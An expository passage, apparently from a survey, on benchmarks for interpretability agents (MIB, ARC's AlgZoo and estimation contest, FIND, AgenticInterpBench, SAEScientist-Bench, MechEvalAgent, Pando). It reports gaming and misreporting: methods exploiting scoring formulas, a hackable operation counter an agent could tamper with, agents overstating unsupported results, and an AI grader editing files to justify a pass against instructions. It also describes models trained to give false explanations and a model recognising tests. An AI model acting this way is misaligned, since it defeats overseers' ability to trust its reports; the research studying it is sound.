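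Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they selected edges, because an edge can seem helpful in one sample of the data and harmful in another. Across ten samples, 9.1 per cent of edges changed sign for IOI in GPT-2, and 6.5 per cent did for multiple-choice questions in Qwen. They therefore used bootstrapping, redrawing the training data ten times with replacement and scoring the edges each time, and kept only edges whose average score was reliably positive or negative.

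On validation data, this filter improved CPR in all six combinations they tried, but it often made CMD much worse. For IOI in Qwen, CPR rose from 2.26 to 2.62 while CMD rose from 0.03 to 0.28. They therefore used a different method for each score. For CPR, they combined the filter with an optimiser that searches for the connected set of edges with the highest total score. For CMD, they dropped the filter and instead required a minimum share of helpful edges. Each method beat the baseline in four of six combinations on the public test set, mostly by small margins. For IOI in GPT-2, for example, CMD fell from 0.0308 to 0.0294.

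The optimiser was much better than the usual step-by-step selection at finding sets of edges with high total scores, but the resulting circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores themselves don't match the edges' true importance. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner in the shared task, because the best method depended on the metric.

### Better understanding or a better fit to the metric

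MIB ranks a method's edges by how much they help when computing CPR, and by the size of their effect, whether helpful or harmful, when computing CMD. A submission can therefore include a different circuit for each score, although the model has only one mechanism.

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a leaderboard entry that took the optimisation of CPR much further. The method, MAttr, learns a score for every component or edge. At each training step, it draws a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the top-scoring parts, overwrites the rest with activations from the partner input, and adjusts the scores to increase the right answer's lead. Because it draws all sizes with equal probability, it trains on something very close to CPR. In September 2026, it was first on the official leaderboard with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

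A perfect copy of the model would score only about 1. An average of 5.6 means that MAttr's circuits favour the right answer several times as strongly as the model does, so the score doesn't measure how closely they resemble the model. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in CPR, noting that the lead has no upper limit and that very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can hide poor faithfulness at others.

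They also object that large circuits dominate the score, even though small circuits are the ones a person has some hope of explaining. Five of MIB's ten circuit sizes contain at most 2 per cent of the edges, but together they cover less than 2 per cent of the area, while the range from half the edges to all of them covers 50 per cent. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25 in that range, because the circuit eventually includes the whole model.

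In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) examined where MAttr's lead came from. They compared its released circuits with those of their own method, JuntaLearner, on MIB's public test set, using whole components instead of edges. Most of MAttr's advantage in CPR was area above the line at 1. The sum of 1 − CMD over the twelve combinations, where 12 is perfect, was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr. MAttr's average CMD was therefore about 0.92, worse than the 0.68 to 0.75 of random rankings in the original comparison, though those rankings were of edges.

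MAttr produces a large lead because its training objective rewards one, and a user could presumably train it to match the model's lead instead. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues capped faithfulness at 1 and gave small circuits more weight, MAttr's circuits scored slightly higher than theirs. So MAttr does find the important components early, but its threefold advantage on the leaderboard greatly exaggerates how much better it is.

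CMD has weaknesses too, as two real faithfulness curves from the same paper show. Both are for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. The first ranking recovers some of the behaviour even with the smallest circuits. The second recovers nothing until the circuit includes about 1 per cent of the candidates, and then overshoots. The second ranking scores better on CPR, by 1.01 to 0.94, and very slightly better on CMD. The first scores better on the capped score that emphasises small circuits, by 0.76 to 0.59.

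MIB's scores test whether a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour but not whether it is necessary, and backup components can hide how much the model relies on a part. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, patching the main group of heads that copy the right name had an effect of only 0.14, because their backups took over, while patching the backups had an effect of 0.74. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues stopped later components from compensating, the effect was 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

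They also tested whether removing a circuit damages only its own task. For four of five tasks on Qwen3-1.7B, removing the circuits found by one version of EAP-IG disrupted the target task about as much as removing those found by the best methods. For three of the five, however, the removal did more damage on average to the other tasks than to the target task, so those circuits evidently contained general-purpose components.

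Several different circuits can also pass the same test. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares the top 200 edges from two scoring methods on two models and ten tasks. Of the edges that either method selected, an average of 42 per cent were selected by both. This is far more than chance would give, but most of the edges were still selected by only one method, possibly because the models compute the same thing in several places. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a method called CEAP finds circuits that are no more faithful overall than those from EAP-IG but are usually more stable from run to run, a difference that a developer who looked only at faithfulness would miss.

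Lowering CMD from 0.7 to 0.03 is real progress in finding the parts of a model that matter. Later gains come largely from small adjustments to edge selection or from overshoot, and they don't show a better understanding of the models. The private test set guards against memorised examples but not against methods that exploit the scoring formula. Selecting agents by CPR would favour those that are good at finding and discarding the parts of a model that hurt its performance.

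### Locating a single variable

MIB's other track starts with a hypothesis about a variable, such as the carried 1 in "17 + 25", and a method must find where the model stores it. The test is an interchange intervention like the ones used to train semi-synthetic transformers. If the experimenter pastes in the carry from "30 + 47", which is 0, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The best baseline was distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses the hypothesis to learn directions in a hidden vector. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into readable features, did no better than the vector's ordinary dimensions. No method convincingly found the carry. DAS reached 65 per cent at the best layer of Llama, and results for Gemma were at chance. The model may not use such a variable. In the shared task, a team that added non-linear functions to DAS raised its average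 accuracy at locating a city's country in Llama from 58 to 70 per cent. This gain needs further checks because, as Arad and colleagues warn, a flexible enough function may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

### Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead judges an explanation by how well it predicts a measurable quantity, usually the model's accuracy. Running the model on enough random inputs gives the true accuracy to any desired precision, so scoring the explanation doesn't require knowing the true mechanism. The prediction has to be a "mechanistic estimate", meaning it is deduced from the model's weights rather than from watching the model on examples.

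ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models for testing this idea. The models were trained in the ordinary way on simple algorithmic tasks. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, compared with 117 million for the smallest model in MIB. Even so, the largest AlgZoo model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

ARC has spent most time on models that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a short internal vector $h$:

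$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, the network multiplies $h$ by a third matrix to get a score for each position. If $h$ has $d$ entries and the list has $n$ numbers, the network has $d + d^2 + nd$ parameters. The smallest case, with $d = n = 2$, has 10.

In a list of two, the second-largest number is the smaller one. The 10-parameter network gets this wrong about once in 13,000 lists. To explain why, ARC analyzed the score for the second position minus the score for the first, which should be negative when the second number is larger. This difference always has the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, with positive coefficients that depend on which of six regions the two numbers fall in. In four regions, comparing the coefficients is enough to prove that the answer is always right. In the other two, the coefficients are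 equal to within about one part in $2^{11}$, so the network errs only when the numbers are almost the same. That gives an error rate of about 1 in $2\pi \times 2^{11}$, or 1 in 13,000, which matches the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for similar precision.

### Surprise accounting

A good estimate isn't yet proof of full understanding, since someone could get one by checking an enormous number of cases. ARC therefore also counts how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. It calls this surprise accounting and measures the surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss:

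$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise in the explanation} + \text{surprise left in the result}$$

For the 10-parameter network, the explanation relies on these checks:

- The signs of the 10 parameters, and whether each of the four entries of $W^{hh}$ is larger than 1 in size, cost 14 bits.
- Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions costs 4 bits.
- The near-equality of the coefficients in the other two regions costs 11 bits each, or 22 in total.

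The total is 40 bits, with almost no surprise left in the result because the estimate is nearly exact. ARC counts a model as fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting its weights. It is plausible that training supplied at least 40 bits here, since making those coefficients almost equal probably took optimisation. If the total were larger than the optimisation, the explanation would contain coincidences that training can't account for, which would suggest that the explanation has missed some structure in the model.

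The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so checking them one by one soon becomes impractical. For the 32-parameter network, which handles three numbers with 98.5 per cent accuracy, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC is less certain that it amounts to full understanding.

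This approach failed on the 432-parameter network, which handles ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. ARC found five neurons that track running maximums, some of them leaving out one earlier number. These values help with the task because, if leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest and the new maximum is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a larger network by hand that reaches 99 per cent accuracy. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections that fit no such description, and the errors in the approximations accumulate. ARC couldn't use what it had learned to estimate the trained network's accuracy adequately.

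By ARC's standard, the explanation is incomplete, although five explained neurons and a working reconstruction would count as a success in many circuit analyses. The standard is useful for testing agents because a plausible story about part of a network isn't enough to meet it. But it is so strict that nearly every agent might currently fail on most of these models, and the test couldn't rank the agents that failed.

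### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd turned an easier version of the problem into a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which uses untrained networks with random weights. ARC hopes to find good estimation methods for these networks first and then adapt them to each step of training. It eventually aims to answer questions such as whether an AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Running the system on many inputs may not answer that, because a capable system might recognise that it is being tested.

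Contestants write a program that receives a network's weights and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer over random inputs. The networks have 256 neurons per layer. AIcrowd gives the score for each network as

$$s = \text{MSE} \times \max\left(0.5, \frac{C}{B}\right)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error, $C$ is the computation used and $B$ is the budget. Lower is better. The formula treats plain sampling neatly. Doubling the number of samples halves the expected error but doubles $C$, so between half the budget and all of it, the score stays the same. A program can beat that figure only by getting more out of each operation than plain sampling does.

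According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the networks grew from 8 layers in the warm-up round to 32 in June, and the total prize money rose to more than $150,000. The compute budget for each 32-layer network was $2.72 \times 10^{11}$ operations, which is enough to run the network on roughly 65,000 inputs if each multiplication and each addition counts as one operation. The reference answers come from about 15,000 times as much sampling.

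Before the contest, ARC had published methods that beat sampling on very wide networks but broke down as the networks got deeper. The move to 32 layers therefore tests the methods' main weakness. AIcrowd scheduled the results for 1 October 2026 and a workshop for December.

The contest has many of the features a developer would want for selecting agents. Anyone can easily generate new test networks, scoring requires no judge, and the final ranking uses networks that no contestant has seen. ARC encourages contestants to use language models, partly to find out how far the models can get by repeatedly improving a well-defined score. It also warns that the tool for counting operations is "definitely hackable", for instance by changing the counts held in memory. Contestants must make sure that their programs don't exploit this, even if a language model wrote them. An agent rewarded on this score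 without such supervision could learn to tamper with the counter instead of improving its estimates. Because random networks contain no learned mechanism, success on them is at most indirect evidence of skill at explaining trained ones.

### What the scores leave unchecked

An entrant can reach a near-perfect CMD on MIB with a list of numbers, one for each edge, without stating what any component does. For larger circuits, working that out is most of the job. For the running-fraction transformer that HyVE had to explain, a correct list would identify the first MLP and the averaging head, but it wouldn't show that the MLP detects the letter x.

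An estimate can be accurate without being readable. ARC wants methods that run automatically on large networks, and their output would be a number backed by a long calculation that perhaps nobody could follow. ARC accepts this, describing its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not as "interpretability". Such a number may be enough for someone who only needs to know how often a system will fail, but someone who wants to know what the system is doing needs an explanation in words. Neither kind of score measures whether an agent can write one.

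## Scoring the explanations that agents write

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) was the first large benchmark for written explanations. It gives agents more than 2,000 small functions to query as black boxes, rather than a network to look inside. The agent picks inputs and sees the outputs until it can describe what the function does. The known answer is the rule that the researchers wrote for each function.

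Nearly half the functions are numeric, such as a straight line or a sine wave. About as many work on strings, for example by reversing a word and then swapping one letter for another. A smaller group imitates parts of a language model. One returns a high value for words about road transport, and another returns a country's capital. Some functions also have noise or a region where the rule breaks down. The capital function might return "undefined" for all of South America, and an agent that never tries a South American country will miss this.

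### Code and prose give different scores

If the agent describes a function in code, the benchmark can simply run the code. For numeric functions, the agent's version $g$ of the true function $f$ counts as a success if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]} < 0.1$$

for inputs between −128 and 128. For string functions, the outputs have to match exactly.

Explanations written in prose need an LLM judge, a language model that grades them. FIND's judge reads the agent's description and three input-output pairs, and picks the pair that fits the description. One pair comes from the real function and the other two from different functions. If the description is "country to capital", the judge should pick "Germany, Berlin" over "Germany, Europe" and "ruby, red". Schwettmann and colleagues found that this test detects small differences, such as "transportation" versus "road transportation",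 better than asking a model to grade how well the agent's description matches the correct one.

The test is still lenient, because a vague description can be enough to rule out two unrelated pairs, and guessing alone scores 33 per cent. On the string functions, the agent built on GPT-4 scored 82 per cent for its prose and 23 per cent for its code. Agents built on Llama-2 scored 33 per cent for their prose, the same as guessing, and often invented a function's outputs instead of running it. Overall, even the best agent failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately.

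The code test can also pass an explanation that is wrong about where a function changes. One function in the paper stays at 9.7, drops steeply around x = 5.7 and then stays at 0.7. The GPT-4 agent measured it at every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5 and 3.81 at 6, but reported that the drop happens between −6 and 0. Putting its code into the formula gives an error of about 0.04, which passes because the code is wrong over only a small part of the range.

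Many failures came from narrow searches. Agents tended to start with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function that responds to arachnids. When Schwettmann and colleagues gave the GPT-4 agent a starting list of ten words, two of them relevant, its score on such functions rose from 56 to 89 per cent.

The follow-up, MAIA, is an agent that experiments on vision models and can generate or edit images to test what a neuron responds to. Its descriptions often predicted a neuron's behaviour about as well as human experts' did. But it still needed human guidance, because it tended to try to confirm its first idea and to draw conclusions from a few images.

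Automatic scores may also underrate explanations written by human experts. *automating interpretability with agents*, a LessWrong post, reports that 38 per cent of 50 manually checked explanations were faulty, for instance too broad or plainly wrong. An automated pipeline called Delphi had written them for features inside the model Gemma-2. An agent built to fix these faults only matched Delphi's automatic scores, and human experts with a full set of tools scored lower than both. The experts' explanations may really have been worse, but it seems at least as likely that the scores missed some of what made them useful.

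### Explaining circuits in AgenticInterpBench

An agent can do well on FIND without knowing anything about neural networks, but AgenticInterpBench, the June 2026 benchmark by Khan and colleagues, requires it to explain a network's parts. For each of the benchmark's 84 transformers, the agent receives the circuit's components and up to five example inputs and outputs. It has to give every component a role tag and a short note on what it does, and then describe the task the whole circuit performs.

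Khan and colleagues wrote the reference answers for all 163 components by hand, using five tags:

| Tag | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position separately | MLP | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more earlier signals | MLP | 33 |
| Indicator | Gives a yes-or-no signal about the current token | MLP | 15 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | Attention head | 32 |
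| Router | Copies content from one position to another | Attention head | 11 |

Scoring the tags requires no judge, but the tags are easy to guess. An agent that called every MLP a mapper and every attention head an aggregator would get 104 of 163 right, or 64 per cent, without running anything. The agents that Khan and colleagues tested scored between 67 and 79 per cent. The best agent closed about 40 per cent of the gap between this guess and a perfect score, and the worst closed less than 10 per cent.

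The notes are harder to guess. Judges give each note 0, 1 or 2 points, and Khan and colleagues rescale the average to between 0 and 1. One agent earned one point for writing that the averaging head in the running-fraction transformer attends mainly to positions with an x. The head does compute the fraction, but it attends equally to all positions so far and averages their flags. If it attended only to the x's, every flag it averaged would be 1, so it could not compute the fraction.

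Two LLM judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, score each note and task description independently, and the lower score counts. Khan and colleagues chose this rule because they consider it worse to credit a false claim about a mechanism than to undervalue an incomplete one. It also limits favouritism, since both judges graded agents built on their own models. Each judge scored its own model's task descriptions five or six points higher than the other judge did, but this didn't change the ranking. GPT-5.4, which is unrelated to Gemini and Claude, put Gemini eight points ahead of Claude on task descriptions, the same gap as in the final scores.

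To check the judges, two graduate students graded a sample without knowing which model had written what. Khan and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two graders agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, so a kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For the notes, a one-point disagreement counts half as much as a two-point one. On 68 notes, kappa was 0.83 between the two students and 0.76 between the students' lower score and the judges' lower score. On 40 task descriptions, the same two kappas were 0.96 and 0.80. The judges therefore agree with the students nearly as well as the students agree with each other, at least on ten simple tasks with short reference answers.

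### How HyVE works and where it fails

HyVE runs a loop of observation, hypothesis and causal test on each component in turn. It has up to five attempts to get the code for each observation or test running. Its instructions are to treat a hypothesis as refuted and form a new one if the test result is ambiguous. HyVE gets the list of tags only after analysing every component, so the list can't influence its hypotheses.

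Two details of this procedure affect the scores. After three unsupported hypotheses, HyVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation, so a note can get full marks even though no test supported it. When HyVE writes the task description, its instructions are to trust the input-output examples over the mechanism if the two conflict.

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on four language models. The last row of the table shows how well the planned interventions tested the hypotheses, as judged by human raters on 17 components.

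| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of notes | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code calls that ran without error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Soundness of planned tests (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The three proprietary models rarely went wrong in forming hypotheses. For each model, 16 of the 17 hypotheses followed fully from what the agent had observed. Only 7 of Qwen's did, and the rest added details that it had no evidence for.

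The agents had trouble at the testing stage. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52 per cent of its code calls ran, and it left more components unresolved than Claude or Gemini. Claude planned weaker tests, but its code almost always ran. Most errors were programming mistakes, such as arrays of the wrong shape, misused library functions or positions miscounted because of the extra token at the start of each input. Khan and colleagues think that a better helper library could prevent many of them. GPT-5.4's low scores may therefore reflect how well it used HyVE's tools as much as how well it reasoned about circuits. The order of the models in this table might change with different tools.

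### Right answers without tests

Khan and colleagues also removed parts of HyVE's loop. One version skipped the observation stage. Another skipped the causal tests and turned its first hypothesis directly into the final answer. The table shows the percentage of correct task descriptions.

| Model | Full HyVE | No observation | No causal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 59 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75 | 57 | 65 |
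| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83 | 73 | 69 |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 25 | 23 | 24 |

Both stages help, but the causal tests add little for some models. Without them, GPT-5.4 scored three points lower on task descriptions, and the quality of its notes fell from 0.46 to 0.45. Gemini lost more, but even without causal tests it beat the full GPT-5.4 version on both measures, so ranking these two agents by either score would favor the one that never checks its hypotheses.

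The comparison with Claude Code shows the same problem. On the 31 circuits that both agents explained using Claude Sonnet 4.6, HyVE scored higher on tags and notes, but both had a task accuracy of 0.767. Claude Code reached that accuracy even though it ran no causal test in about half of the cases and never loaded the model in four.

This is possible because an agent can often work out the task from the examples without opening the model. One circuit turns (2, 4, 6) into (6, 12, 18). That could mean "multiply by 3", but an example of a different length shows that the factor is the length of the list. The examples don't show which component finds the length and which one multiplies, so the notes are a better test of interpretability than the task description. Even so, an agent can sometimes guess a component's role correctly from the examples and the component's type.

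The benchmark is meant to find agents that people can trust on models that don't already have explanations. A user of such an agent can't check its answer against a key, so the experiments are the main reason to believe it. Skipping tests when the answer seems obvious would save computing power, and would be reasonable if the only goal were to explain these 84 circuits, but they already have explanations. Khan and colleagues accordingly describe the version without tests as a diagnostic only, and say that even a correct guess needs causal validation before anyone accepts it as a mechanism.

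Haklay and colleagues ran into the same limit when they compared their agent with a one-shot system, which had to explain a fixed batch of experimental results in a single pass. The agent followed up its ideas, for example by checking whether an attention head that tracks names in sentences about Mary and John also works for "the company" and "the client". The one-shot system couldn't run follow-up checks, but the two scored about the same, and the scoring couldn't reward the agent's extra work.

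### Scoring an answer by its causal effects

One remedy is to ask for an answer that an experimenter can test by intervention. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder for the model Gemma-2-9B. The agent searches the autoencoder's 131,072 features for the one that best represents a concept, such as Portuguese text. It can submit texts and see which features respond to them. Its answer is a feature number, so nobody has to judge a prose explanation.

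The benchmark then measures what the chosen feature does. One score measures how well the feature separates Portuguese text from other text, including English text about Portuguese. Another measures steering, which adds the feature's direction to the model's activations as it writes. An LLM judge rates how strongly the concept appears in the output, and the steering score is the gain over the better of two controls, the unmodified model and a random direction. A third score compares how prominently the agent's feature and an expert's choice respond to the concept. An agent can outscore the expert by finding a better feature, which a fixed answer key wouldn't allow.

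Tan, He and colleagues tested ten agents on recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 on separating texts, close to the experts' 98.9. The best agent score on steering was 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts. The text-separation score alone would have made the agents look almost as good as the experts, but many of the features the agents chose responded to the concept and did little to produce it. The steering comparison isn't perfectly even, because the evaluators tuned the strength for the agents' features on a few prompts and used a preset strength for the experts'. The agents also often misread their own measurements, as the GPT-4 agent had done on FIND three years earlier.

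### Grading the research process

Another remedy is to grade how the agent reached its answer. Reading the write-up isn't enough for this. *Into the Unknown* (2026), discussing research benchmarks, points out that a convincing paper may report experiments that the agent didn't carry out as described.

Bai and colleagues therefore built an evaluator, MechEvalAgent, that runs the code. They used it on the 30 interpretability projects in which they found so many failures. It first checks whether the plan, the code, the results and the conclusions agree with one another. A fresh session of the model then tries to reproduce the results from the plan and the code, without seeing the report, so that it can't copy the conclusions. Finally, the evaluator tests the findings on a new model or new data. It records its verdicts on a checklist of yes-or-no items, such as whether the conclusions match the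 results in the notebook.

Some of the failures it found are blatant. One agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis about the circuit for indirect object identification, although the proposed circuit retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance. Another agent computed its main measure on only the first 20 examples and didn't say so. It reported 0.66, but the result on the full data was 0.72. This error made the findings look worse than they were, but a reader of the report couldn't have known about it.

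MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80 per cent of checklist items and caught 67 of the 87 failures the experts had found. Versions that couldn't run the code, or saw only the report, agreed with the experts about 45 per cent of the time on average. The full version usually evaluated an agent's project in less than half an hour. It missed some errors that required closer reading, such as a supposed average that came from a single task.

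The results are promising, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Only one person reviewed each project, and all three reviewers had co-written the paper. MechEvalAgent checked each project three times and marked an item as failed if any run failed it, which probably helps explain why it found 51 problems that the reviewers had missed. The agreement figure also isn't corrected for chance. If both graders passed 80 per cent of items, unrelated verdicts would agree 68 per cent of the time, and an observed agreement of 80 per cent would mean a kappa of only 0.38.

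Khan and colleagues found similarly low agreement when they tried to grade part of the process. Their two human raters had a kappa of 0.37 on whether HyVE's planned tests were sound, and 0.46 on a larger sample from two of the models. They left this measure out of the official scores for that reason. MechEvalAgent, an automated grader, sometimes edited a project's files in early runs to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, so Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access.

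*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) avoids judges by computing process scores for AI research agents from recorded signals, such as by comparing an agent's final result with the best one it reached along the way. This works because the tasks return a score at every checkpoint. Interpretability agents normally get no such scores, but the makers of a known-answer benchmark could produce them by grading each of HyVE's successive hypotheses against the answer key, without showing the agent the grades. They could then see whether the agent's experiments were moving it towards the truth.

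They could also search the logs for causal interventions, which would have exposed the four cases where Claude Code never loaded the model. It's harder to tell from a log whether an intervention tested the right thing. One HyVE plan for the averaging head in the running-fraction transformer was to replace the head's output with its average and see whether the fractions changed. That could show that the head matters, but not whether it attends to every position or mainly to the x's.

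## Planting hidden rules and behaviours in language models

Researchers can also plant a known behaviour in an ordinary language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a specialised dataset. For example, fine-tuning on a few thousand conversations in which an assistant flatters people will produce a model that does the same. Researchers call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of humans.

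Fine-tuning a model to follow a hidden rule or habit gives a different kind of answer key from a planted circuit. Researchers who use SIIT choose which attention head will carry which variable and train the network to match. When they fine-tune a model instead, they choose only what it should do, and gradient descent finds some way of doing it, so they don't know which components produce the behaviour. They can score an agent's description of the behaviour, or its predictions of what the model will do, but they can't check a claim about a particular component.

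A model with a planted rule or behaviour is a full language model, with all the superposition and irrelevant knowledge that small built transformers lack. The task also resembles a real audit, where someone wants to know whether a model does anything its developers haven't noticed. The drawback is that an agent may be able to find the answer without looking inside the model. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) defines black-box methods as those that only feed a model tokens and sample what comes next, while white-box methods need access to its activations. Asking the model about its hidden behaviour is a black-box method, and it sometimes works.

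### A hidden rule over ten fields

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for finding out when white-box tools add anything to black-box ones. It has 720 target models, all fine-tuned from Gemma-2-2B, a chat model with 2 billion parameters. Each uses a hidden rule to decide, depending on the scenario, whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violates policy. Every input has ten named fields. Five have two possible values, such as a car's colour (black or white), and five are numbers, such as its price.

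The rules are randomly generated decision trees of depth 1 to 4, in which the answer to one question determines the next. A tree of depth $d$ depends on $d$ of the ten fields, and every path through it tests all of them. It has $2^d - 1$ questions and $2^d$ end points, each labelled yes or no. Zhong and colleagues trained each model on 100,000 examples and kept it only if it followed its rule on more than 95 per cent of new inputs. They claim only that the model makes the same decisions as the tree, not that it contains anything like one.

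In the policy scenario, called oversight_defection, a request might arrive in the deployment phase, on turn 12 of a conversation, five minutes after the previous request. The user is unauthorised and has a trust score of 22 out of 100. The request scores 85 for complexity and 90 for risk. Tool access is enabled, oversight is low and logging is off. Suppose that the hidden rule checks the oversight level first, then logging, and then whether the risk score is above 70. For this request, the path runs through "low", "off" and "above 70", and the model answers yes. (This tree is only an illustration, because it doesn't divide the inputs evenly enough for the benchmark.)

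Zhong and colleagues trained a third of the models to add the true reason for their answer, which here would be low oversight, no logging and high risk. Another third learned to give a reason from a second tree that shares no fields with the real one. Such a model might answer yes and explain that the user is unauthorised, the complexity is above 80 and the trust score is below 50. This explanation sounds plausible because all three facts are true of the request, but none of them affects the decision. The remaining models learned only to answer yes or no. There were 20 models for each combination of depth, scenario and type of explanation, or 20 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 720 in total.

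In Pando, an agent sees ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's decisions, usually with one tool's output on the same inputs. GPT-5.1 turns this into a written rule, and GPT-4.1 uses the rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs. The score is the share it predicts correctly. Because only the tool output changes, a difference in score reflects what that output contributed. But the agents can't choose their own experiments, so Pando is a better test of tools than of investigative skill.

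Ten examples may not show everything the model decides. If all eight end points of a depth-3 tree are equally likely, ten random inputs will miss about two of them on average. At depth 4, they will miss about eight of the sixteen. A tool that reads the model's internals might show what it decides in the missed cases.

### The elicitation confounder

One of Pando's agents asks the model for its reasons by prefilling, which means starting the model's reply with the decision and the word "because" and letting the model continue for ten tokens. On models with truthful explanations, this agent predicts 81.8 per cent of decisions correctly.

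Suppose a developer lets an agent use a sparse autoencoder and chat with those models, and the agent scores 82 per cent. Asking the models would have been enough, but the developer could easily mistake the score for evidence that the autoencoder works. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder. If black-box questioning can recover a behaviour, an agent's success with a white-box tool doesn't show that the tool helped.

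They also prove a limit on how much a tool can add:

$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

$D$ stands for the ten examples, $V$ for the model's own explanation and $W$ for the tool's output. $X$ is a new input and $Y$ is the model's decision on it. $\mathrm{Acc}^{*}$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that sees $X$ and the listed information. $I$ is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already knows everything else.

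The left-hand inequality holds because an ideal predictor can ignore a useless tool. The right-hand one holds because an ideal predictor always chooses the more likely answer, so the tool can improve its accuracy only by changing the probability of "yes". The gain can't be larger than the average change in that probability, which Pinsker's inequality limits according to how much new information the tool provides. If the tool's output only repeats what the examples and the explanation already reveal, there is no gain.

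The limit is loose. A gain of 5 percentage points requires at least $2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.005$ nats of information, or about 0.007 bits per decision, so even a slightly informative tool could in principle produce it. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing experiments in which only the tool changes and the examples and explanation stay fixed. It applies only to ideal predictors, and a real agent may get worse when it receives more information.

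Pando's experiment differs from the formula only in that the prefilling agent alone saw the models' explanations, while the white-box agents got the examples and their tool's output. On the truthful models, it therefore compares asking a model for an explanation with looking inside it, and doesn't measure how much looking inside would add for an agent that had already asked.

### Which tools helped

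The table gives the percentage of decisions that each agent predicted correctly, averaged over the three scenarios and all depths.

| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation (prefilling) | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
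| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The gradient tool measures how strongly the model's preference for "yes" over "no" responds to small changes in the tokens of each field. RelP makes a similar measurement with a modified calculation. The logit lens converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into scores for words, as if that layer were the last. Circuit tracing follows the influence of one feature on another through the network.

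Reading the model's explanation is the best approach when the explanation is true and the worst when it is false. When explanations are absent or false, the two gradient methods add roughly 3 to 5 points to the score from the examples alone. The other three white-box tools never add more than half a point, and circuit tracing lowers the agent's score by 2.3 points on the truthful models. Each average has a margin of error of about 2 points, so small differences mean little, but the gradient methods come out ahead in all three columns.

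Accuracy understates how much the gradient methods find. Zhong and colleagues also checked which fields each agent named in its rule, using F1, a score that penalises both wrong and missing fields. On models without explanations, RelP raised F1 from 61.6 to 78.4. At depth 4, RelP had an F1 of 56.7, compared with 34.0 for the examples alone, although its accuracy was only 60.8, compared with 57.2. The agent often identified the fields that mattered but couldn't work out the thresholds from ten examples.

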